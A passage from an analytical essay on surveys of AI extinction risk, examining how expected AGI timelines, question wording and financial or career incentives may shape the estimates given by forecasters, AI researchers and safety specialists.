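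Some of the disagreement about danger may be about how long a catastrophe would take. When the follow-up survey extended the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 1% to 3%, while the specialists' rose only from 6% to 7%. This reduced the gap between the two groups from sixfold to a little over twofold.

### Sceptics who expect powerful AI

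*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a similar result from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Expectations about whether this kind of AI will arrive by then therefore explain none of the difference between the groups' final risk estimates, which were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group.

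They did differ by 405 years on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement: how long it will take AI to far surpass people in all relevant domains, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics thought that many important tasks would still require people, and that AI would need physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe harm.

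That gap is hard to attribute to views on timing alone, because anyone confident that people will keep control of AI has to give a late date for losing it. The sceptics' date may follow from their optimism about safety, rather than the other way round.

The groups' thousand-year estimates were close, at 40% and 30%, but they covered a broader set of outcomes than existential catastrophe. Measured by the ratio between the groups, most of the convergence came from this change in outcomes rather than from the later deadline. For the same broad set before 2100, the medians were 35% and 7.6%. Broadening the outcomes had already reduced the ratio from about 170 to about 5, and extending the deadline then reduced it to 1.3.

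The concerned group thought it 43% likely that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics thought it 2% likely. Assuming such growth raised the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.5%, still about a fiftieth of the concerned group's 26%. Expecting transformative AI sooner need not make someone more worried, since eight of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe less likely, and some argued that it would show people could control very powerful AI.

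### A thirteen-year shift in one year

If expected arrival dates strongly affect risk estimates, a large shift in those dates should change the estimates, and ESPAI seems to offer a test of this. In its aggregate forecast, which combines answers from two ways of asking for dates, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The risk estimates that Grace and colleagues report for the last two surveys show no matching rise.

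| ESPAI estimate | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment: median | 5% | 5% |
| The same: mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment: median | 10% | 10% |
| The same: mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| HLMI's long-run effect is extremely bad: median | 5% | 5% |
| The same: mean | 14% | 9% |

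None of these risk questions had a deadline, and the last one assumed that HLMI would arrive, so this is weaker evidence that timing doesn't matter than it looks. Someone who is sure that HLMI will arrive eventually has no arithmetical reason to change her answers when she moves its arrival from 2060 to 2047. The comparison mainly tests whether researchers thought an earlier arrival would be more dangerous, perhaps because it would leave less time to prepare. On average, they apparently did not, or something else reassured them, such as governments beginning to discuss AI regulation in 2023.

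Even the question about the next hundred years, which ESPAI first asked in 2023, would have been a poor test of the idea. A question with a twenty-year deadline would have been much better. If the chance of HLMI arriving is the same every year, moving the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving from 38 years away to 24 raises the chance of arrival within a century from 84% to 94%. A researcher who puts the risk at 6% given arrival would move from 5% to 5.7%, and would probably answer 5% both times. Over twenty years, the chance of arrival would rise from 31% to 44%, so her risk estimate should also rise by more than two-fifths.

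The surveys also had different respondents, and only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022. The true change in the mean answer could have ranged from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4, so a small effect of timing could easily have gone undetected.

Comparisons between groups within the 2023 survey are also inconclusive. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher risk estimates and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Expecting AI sooner may have made them more worried, but a third factor, such as education or the local debate about AI, is at least as plausible an explanation, because the extinction question most of them answered had no deadline. Timing cannot explain why senior researchers were slightly less worried, since time in the field had no significant effect on when people expected HLMI.

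### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do. In the eighth round of the LEAP panel, held in April and May 2026, both groups gave a median 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected the agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system had to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

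Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. If the 20% chance that it doesn't is included, the experts' even-odds date is closer to 2057. The superforecasters' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, whereas superforecasters in the XPT's follow-up survey gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. The new definition of AGI is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, and the two groups of superforecasters may not be the same people. But if superforecasters still see a 1% risk of extinction given AGI, their overall estimate of the risk should now be at least 0.4%. That is three times the 0.13% implied by the earlier survey, but only a third of the specialists' 1.2%.

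The institute's account of this round gives no new extinction estimates to compare with that prediction. It reports that both groups now expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they expected in 2025, and that superforecasters' expectations rose more. Most people in both groups (69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts) still thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

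The safety leaders surveyed before the February 2026 summit expected AGI much sooner. The median date by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. Those who expected it sooner also tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, and with 59 respondents the true value could be close to zero or nearly twice as strong. The latest date anyone gave was 2045, so presumably almost all of them thought AGI very likely by 2100, and differences in how likely they thought it was can explain little of the correlation. Those with earlier dates may have given higher risk estimates because they expected less time to prepare, or a generally dramatic view of AI may have shaped both answers.

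Different beliefs about when AGI will arrive can probably explain only part of the gap in risk estimates between safety specialists and other experts. If a safety specialist is certain that AGI will arrive by 2100, a LEAP expert gives it an 80% chance, and they agree on everything else, the specialist's risk estimate for 2100 will be only 1.25 times the expert's. Safety researchers' estimates are likely two to six times those of other AI researchers.

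People's expectations about timing may also reflect selection, since those who expect AGI within a decade have more reason to take an interest in it than those who expect it much later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation that encourages work on AI risk, cautions that one group of successful forecasters, Samotsvety, is "selected for interest in AI". In January 2023 Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 81% chance by 2100. Hadshar compares these figures with the XPT superforecasters' 1% and 75%. The definitions differed, but both groups had good records, and their estimates were close for 2100 and very far apart for 2030.

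Timing can matter as much as anything else for forecasts with a near deadline, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. The LEAP experts' median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. An expert who shared that view could agree with Hubinger only by thinking that AGI, if it came, would be more likely than not to kill everyone within a few years, or that weaker systems could do so first.

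## How much the answers depend on the wording of the question

ESPAI's forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 averages two very different answers. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Answers in both formats are points on the same curve of probability over time, but Grace and colleagues found that the first format put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. If the chance is the same every year, that means a 56% chance of HLMI within 20 years in the first format and 33% in the second.

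People were randomly assigned a format, so the two halves are very unlikely to have held such different beliefs beforehand. The gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording or response format rather than its content. If risk estimates are also this sensitive to wording or format, engaged and less engaged people may give different estimates partly because they react differently to the question.

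### Having no view and being unsure

In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse studied a group of Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews, for example on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have matched less well over four years than over two, but they matched about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and that the rest had never formed any and answered more or less at random. He called these answers non-attitudes.

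Having no view is different from being unsure. Someone about to toss a fair coin doesn't know how it will land, but she will put the chance at 50% whether you ask for a percentage, odds or the chance of tails. An AI researcher might think the risk of extinction could reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 30%, settle on 8%, and give that figure however you ask. A colleague who says 5% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds probably had no number in mind before being asked.

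Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that vague questions had made Americans' opinions look less stable than they were. Questions about AI are often vague too, so a framing effect may occur because people read two wordings as different questions, each of which they could answer sensibly.

### Tasks, occupations and extinction

ESPAI's largest framing effect might be of this kind. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and others gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet the aggregate date for a 50% chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

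Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years between the answers about tasks and those about all occupations in all three surveys, and don't know what causes it. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about whole jobs may make full automation seem further away than thinking about tasks does. Some people may also have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, although they were supposed to consider only what was feasible.

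Answers to the three extinction questions differed much less. The median was 10% for the question about human inability to control AI and 5% for the other two. It is odd that the control question had the higher median, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Each respondent saw only one of the three questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But the control question's mean was also higher than the general question's, by about 2.7 standard errors, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

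Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same pattern in 1982 among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations. Their figures were higher than those of a group that estimated the chance of a break in relations for any reason. A specific cause makes an event easier to imagine. ESPAI's respondents may also have misread the control question as being about how likely extinction would be if people were unable to control AI, in which case a higher answer would be reasonable.

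Some changes of wording made no difference. When Grace and colleagues added research on biased AI systems to their examples of safety research, respondents were no more or less likely to want society to give safety higher priority. The forecasts can still help track changes of opinion despite framing effects. Even the later of the two HLMI estimates from 2023, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also found framing effects in every prediction question of the 2016 survey, and no clear guidance on which format is more accurate.

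### From 2% to one in 30 million

The largest framing effect comes from the XPT team's work with the public. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of various disasters by 2100. The median was 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the team showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a tossed coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance that a person dies from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. Participants then gave their estimate for each disaster in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

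The second figure is 600,000 times lower than the original 2%. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) summarises evidence that a "5% chance" generally seems less risky to people than "1 in 20", so someone trying to express a given level of worry might give a higher probability when answering in percentages. Some people also think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500, because 700 is the larger number. Anyone who made that mistake in the follow-up would have entered a larger X to express more worry.

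The examples probably mattered more. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when his team removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. Other people seem to think of a much larger number as small. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

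The lower figures are not a reliable guide to the public's real opinion. The XPT's forecasters put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 1 in 25,000. The public's estimate of 1 in 15 million is 600 times lower, even though it also covers AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

Examples can also make an estimate more accurate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

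When Karger gave that interview, his team had not tried the experiment on specialists or superforecasters. The results show how weakly some members of the public hold their estimates, but not whether alignment researchers hold theirs any more firmly.

### Whether engagement makes answers steadier

If people form views by engaging with the arguments about AI risk, the wording of a question should affect their answers less the more they engage. Suppose people with a formed view put the risk at 6% on average however the question is asked, while everyone else averages 10% when asked for a percentage and 2% when asked for odds. If a fifth of light readers and four-fifths of heavy readers have formed a view, a survey would find the following averages.

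| Invented group | With a formed view | Average when asked for a percentage | Average when asked for odds | Gap between formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light readers | 20% | 9.2% | 2.8% | 6.4 points |
| Heavy readers | 80% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 1.6 points |

The gap between percentage and odds answers is four times as large among light readers as among heavy readers. Heavy readers look less worried than light readers when they answer in percentages but more worried when they answer in odds, so the correlation between reading and worry changes direction. In both groups, people with formed views put the risk at 6%, so neither correlation shows that reading makes anyone more or less worried.

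ESPAI's data could be used to test whether the effect of wording depends on how much respondents had thought about the subject, since the survey assigned question formats at random and asked about amount of thought. Grace and colleagues report the framing effects and the answers by amount of thought, but not the framing effects at each level of thought. Of the 1,714 people who gave usable HLMI forecasts, probably about 700 had thought a lot and 390 only a little. If individual answers typically vary by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, that is enough people to distinguish a twofold gap between formats in one group from a 1.4-fold gap in the other. The test would work less well for extinction, because the control question raised the mean by only 3.2 percentage points and the standard error on a comparison of that effect between the groups would be about 3 points.

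*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both formats to ask AI researchers and the public when AI systems will have experiences of their own. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. Among people asked instead for the chance by 2034, the median answer was 25% for researchers and 30% for the public. If the chance is the same every year from 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 implies 23% by 2034, so the researchers' answers were slightly more consistent. This is at most a hint that expertise makes answers more consistent, because the difference is small and depends on that assumption, and the questions weren't about risk.

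Safety researchers' answers hint in the other direction. Their median was 10% in the 2020 survey by Carlier and colleagues and 30% on a narrower question in Bensinger's survey the next year. Different people answered the two surveys, so wording may not explain the gap. But if it explains even half of it, safety researchers, the most engaged group, are about as sensitive to wording as ESPAI's respondents.

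AI Impacts has an indirect argument that AI researchers would not lower their estimates as the public did after seeing examples of rare events. It reasons that if such examples lowered most people's estimates, researchers who think a lot about AI risk would eventually come across some and lower theirs. But in ESPAI, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

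This is a fair point against the idea that a little reflection makes high estimates fall sharply. But it is far from a test, because a person can think about AI for years without ever comparing extinction with a lightning strike. Some people who decided the risk was one in a million may also have stopped thinking about it. Testing the idea would require showing the examples to a random half of a group of AI researchers and checking whether the examples changed answers less among those who had thought more about AI.

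AI Impacts also doubts that researchers who answered 5% meant something tiny, since anyone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants a whole number should enter 0% or 1%. The public experiment counts against this argument, because its participants gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause and later gave 1 in 15 million. They may have changed their minds after seeing the examples, but in that case the 5% was not a firm belief. AI Impacts has a stronger argument in the many researchers who gave estimates well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny risk. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might also make them less sensitive to the question's wording, which is plausible but untested.

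### Whether the numbers can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these estimates at all. An insurer can base the chance of a car crash on records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have a physical model and have observed thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither a record of similar events nor a reliable theory, so they rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such judgment is not enough to justify restricting people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models.

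Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a good record on other questions cannot show whose judgment to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events of all kinds, the better forecaster would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under a common scoring rule.

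That number is so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, few of them about rare events. If both answered the same 1,100 or so questions about events with a true chance below 1%, the better one would score higher about 95% of the time. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Someone who gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance should expect about three of them to happen, but if each really has a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will. Researchers can therefore identify who exaggerates rare risks in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor seem right to doubt that someone who is good at estimating deaths from lightning is also good at estimating extinction from AI.

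They add that scoring rules encourage high estimates, because one popular rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. This incentive can't explain much about the XPT's extinction estimates for 2100, since the organisers did not reward participants for accuracy on those questions.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, repeats Narayanan and Kapoor's case more bluntly and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk quotes Grace and colleagues' admission that their respondents do not seem to be accurate forecasters, but omits their view that AI researchers are still among the people best placed to make an educated guess. The article also shows how easily the terms of an estimate change in retelling, as it quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade and a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030.

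AI Impacts replies that policy already depends on guesses about the future. A government that leaves AI companies alone is guessing that the danger is small, with no better data. AI Impacts agrees that the estimates are rough and thinks they should lead to more careful analysis, not action on the exact numbers. That seems right. A safety test that is worth running whether the risk is 1% or 10% is still worth running if wording can change estimates tenfold, but a policy that makes sense at 5% and not at 2% needs better evidence than these surveys.

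### Stable medians and stock numbers

In AI Impacts' ESPAI surveys from 2016 to 2023, every median for extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5% or 10%. This stability is AI Impacts' best evidence that its results don't depend on wording. The public's answers vary much more. Rethink Priorities found a median of about 15% among Americans for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The XPT team's public sample gave 2% for the same event. The difference is consistent with researchers having firmer views than the public, but the ESPAI medians all come from one team using similar questions and the same response format.

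Larger differences between questions can make researchers look less worried. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggests they are not concerned about that threat. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI, so the two may have reached different kinds of people. The results may also be compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry mostly about fake videos. In ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

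A stable median doesn't show that individuals have stable views. If thousands of people with no opinion answered by spinning a wheel numbered from 0 to 10, the median would be about 5 every year. Converse's respondents were unstable as individuals, which can be discovered only by questioning the same people again. ESPAI's respondents gave the same median, 20%, in 2016, 2022 and 2023 for the chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of HLMI. They may have held a steady opinion through seven years of upheaval in AI, or 20% may just be a comfortable answer for something that seems possible but unlikely.

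People can also give stable answers without much thought, by repeating a number they have heard. Axios reported odds of 10% and 20% in the week millions of people discovered p(doom), and Shendruk lists the estimates of five well-known figures in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the medians published from the XPT to influence later forecasters. They also think that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. An engineer whose colleagues say "10%" every week at lunch will probably answer 10%, or 1 in 10, in any format. Her framing effect would be close to zero, as it would be if she had worked out the risk for herself.

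A respondent is less likely to have heard a figure for a specific question than for the overall risk. Examples are the chance of extinction by 2060 if AGI arrives in 2040, and how much that chance would fall if governments delayed AGI by ten years. If her answers to a dozen such questions are consistent with one another, and still are a year later, she probably has a view of her own, though it may be wrong. If they contradict one another while her overall estimate stays at 10%, she has probably taken that estimate from other people.

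Stock numbers can't explain all of ESPAI's results, though. Its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, seven years before the *New York Times* called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic".

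## Money, careers and reputation

People may also favour a risk estimate because it benefits them. If such incentives are strong enough, alignment researchers could give higher estimates than other AI researchers even if neither group understood the danger better.

### Reasons to estimate low or high

Money is the most obvious reason to give a low estimate of the risk. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and the share price closed 17% higher that day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Employees who own stock in such a company lose money if customers are scared off or governments restrict its products. They also want to think well of their work. An engineer who suspects that her models could kill everyone can resign, carry on with a bad conscience, or look for a flaw in the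 argument, which is the easiest of the three.

Reputation can have the same effect. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that academics who bring up automated AI research risk ridicule. In videos collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade had little reason to include employees who were content with their laboratories.

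Other incentives favour high estimates. Alignment researchers have jobs and grants because their funders think the danger is real. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, guesses that "doomers" have attracted close to a billion dollars in funding. A high estimate can also win respect among people who already worry about AI, and a researcher who says she has stopped worrying may lose friends and grants.

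An alignment researcher at an AI company may find a middling estimate of the risk, such as 10% or 20%, the most convenient. Her work is then vital, and she can still defend her employer, especially if she thinks less careful rivals would otherwise build the same systems. A negligible risk would make her team unnecessary, while a risk of 80% would make it hard to justify working there. This may be one reason Bensinger's respondents at OpenAI gave much lower estimates than those at MIRI, which has no AI products to sell. But selection could also explain the gap, since someone who puts the risk at 80% is unlikely to apply to OpenAI.

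### Beliefs, statements and resignations

Incentives can change what people believe, what they say and who stays in the job. Suppose a company employs 100 engineers. If 40 of them put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% and the other 60 put it at 2%, the average is 9.2%. The table shows what different surveys would find if an incentive had only one of these effects.

| Effect of the incentive | Average of public statements by staff | Anonymous survey of staff | Anonymous survey of staff and leavers |
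|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Half the worried engineers say 5% in public | 6.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Half the worried engineers resign | 6.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| All the worried engineers come to believe 10% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Anonymity corrects only for people's reluctance to state their views in public. To correct for resignations, researchers would have to find the people who left. A survey taken at a single time can't detect a change in belief, because the engineers now sincerely believe the lower estimate.

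Anonymity also helps only if employees trust it. A list experiment avoids this problem. Half the staff read three harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half read those three plus "AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction". If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% of staff agree with the extra statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer. If only 25% agree when a manager asks directly, about 15% of staff are hiding their worry. The method needs large samples. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of about 1 in the number of statements they agree with, the 40% estimate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

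Some anecdotal evidence suggests that AI company staff hide their worry. Jacob Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

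The best systematic evidence on employers is still the 2023 ESPAI, in which industry and academic researchers had the same median risk estimate. If company pay strongly lowered people's private estimates, industry researchers should have given lower figures, unless something else, such as inside knowledge, raised their estimates by a similar amount. But most industry researchers probably own no stock in frontier companies, and ESPAI's published results do not separate respondents who do from those who don't.

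### Who paid for speaking out

Coxon gave up his job and the chance to earn Anthropic stock when he made his warning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. He had been there for four months, and employees must stay for six to keep any of their stock. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if his warning made AI companies seem more valuable. But he had also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, so he seems unlikely to have been trying to promote it.

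Coxon also became famous, though some of the attention was unpleasant. Marcus, who thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, says people spread lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Coxon's sacrifice makes it hard to believe he was lying for money. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

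Mills points out that, before Coxon, researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. If so, unvested stock keeps some worried people in their jobs for a while, and a survey of current staff will include people who are waiting to leave.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon the next day and kept his job. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, which also made his own field sound vitally important. But he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, an awkward admission to make to customers a few weeks before a share sale. Axios reported that many people took his post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls the post officially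 sanctioned, while Stanciuc describes it as unprompted. Hubinger may have been sincere even if Anthropic approved it.

The writer Cal Newport accepted that the Anthropic researchers meant what they said, and objected that they had no interest in stopping. Hubinger's staying at Anthropic doesn't reveal much about his beliefs. He may stay because he doesn't really believe his own figure, or because he believes that rivals would build superintelligence anyway and that his work makes extinction less likely.

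Employees of rival companies also spoke up. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the industry needed to slow down, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more in one of Palisade's videos. Neither had an obvious stake in Anthropic's share sale, though both work on safety and would gain standing if more people took the danger seriously. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo reasonably asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the share sale brought in billions, but the trade is hypothetical.

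Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior staff usually own the most stock, so if owning stock led people to underestimate the danger, they should be among the least concerned. But stock could still have that effect, because senior staff may also know more, or may already be rich enough to care less about further gains. Critics who see the warnings as advertising would also expect the largest shareholders to sound the most alarmed. Marks was giving his impression of his colleagues, so his remark is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

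People who reject the warnings also have interests at stake. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed them as a "doom loop" while his department was fighting Anthropic in court. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Yann LeCun, who considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, has founded an AI company, AMI Labs. Elon Musk also has a large stake in AI but has put the risk at around 20%, so similar commercial interests have evidently not led him and LeCun to similar estimates.

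### Whether danger sells AI

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues that a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, since an AI that could wipe out civilisation could surely deal with your email. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. Seymour uses Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it, but does not doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith. Both writers address why warnings might be good for business, which leaves open why employees believe the danger is real.

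Any one employee probably has little to gain from warning about AI catastrophe to raise the share price, though some critics suggest this is the motive. If a warning raised the value of a $2 trillion company by 0.1%, the company would be worth $2 billion more, but an employee with $10 million of stock would gain only $10,000, too little to justify risking her job. The company therefore has a much stronger financial reason to encourage such warnings than any one employee has to start making them.

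Anthropic's share prospectus is a better test, because the company wrote it for investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. But American securities law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong. If talk of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic should have emphasized it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company did the opposite, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. The company was much more open about the power of its technology, and presented AI that improves AI as essential to beating its rivals. That suggests it expected the technology's power, rather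 than its danger, to attract investors.

Anthropic also told investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, demanded a pause in the share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. The sale went ahead about ten weeks later, so the damage was limited. The Pentagon had by then moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, but their dispute was about the company's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic might have lost the work over those restrictions even if it had never mentioned extinction.

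The success of Anthropic's share sale does not prove that warnings of catastrophe attract investors. Investors may have bought because the company's revenue had grown by 45% in three months, and they might have paid more without the warnings. Now that the shares trade every day, an economist could check whether they rise, relative to other technology shares, after employees warn of extinction. The effect would be hard to isolate from that of other news. On the day Coxon resigned, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for a Millennium Prize problem. That news could have moved the share price of any AI company.

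Some critics suspect that the big companies want regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors more. The New York politician Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. That would be surprising if OpenAI wanted strict rules, though it may want some rules and not others. It better supports Bores's own complaint that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite.

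Marcus thinks a decade of warnings has made the companies richer, because investors put in billions more after each one. He may be right, but AI was also improving rapidly, and investors would have noticed that without the warnings. Marketing cannot explain how the worry began, because ESPAI's respondents were already about as worried in 2016 as in later surveys. That was five years before Anthropic existed, and few of the respondents had an AI product to sell to the public.

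### Who pays for the surveys

Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI risk, funded the 2023 ESPAI and the Forecasting Research Institute's debate between sceptics and worried specialists. An AI safety fellowship funded Field's survey. Much of the evidence on whether engagement goes with worry therefore comes from researchers whose funders take the danger seriously.

Open Philanthropy's money probably did not change ESPAI's answers directly. Most respondents were not safety researchers, and they received $50 whatever they answered. A funder has more influence over which questions researchers ask and which projects happen. Several of ESPAI's questions were about extinction, and a team funded by a company that sells medical AI might have asked about cures instead.

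Both teams have published results that don't help their funder's cause. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that eight weeks of argument barely changed the sceptics' views, and Grace and colleagues reported that the forecasts they collected depended heavily on how the questions were worded. This is mildly reassuring, although nobody knows how many results researchers left unpublished. To test the funder's influence properly, a funder worried about AI catastrophe and a sceptical one could each hire a team to write its own questionnaire, then send the two versions to random halves of the same list of AI researchers. Any difference between the estimates would show how much the funder's choice of team and questions mattered.

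### Why opposite motives do not cancel

When both sides have something to gain, their biases can create a disagreement and shift the overall average instead of cancelling out. Suppose 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers would all put the risk at 10% if they had no stake in the answer, but incentives raise the safety researchers' estimates to 15% and lower the capabilities researchers' to 7%. The safety researchers' estimates are now about twice as high, and the overall average has fallen to 7.8% because there are more capabilities researchers.

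Safety researchers give estimates perhaps two to six times those of other AI researchers, and incentives could explain much of that gap. Incentives are a less convincing explanation for why most AI researchers give low estimates, because academics gave the same median as industry researchers even though most academics have no AI company stock to protect.

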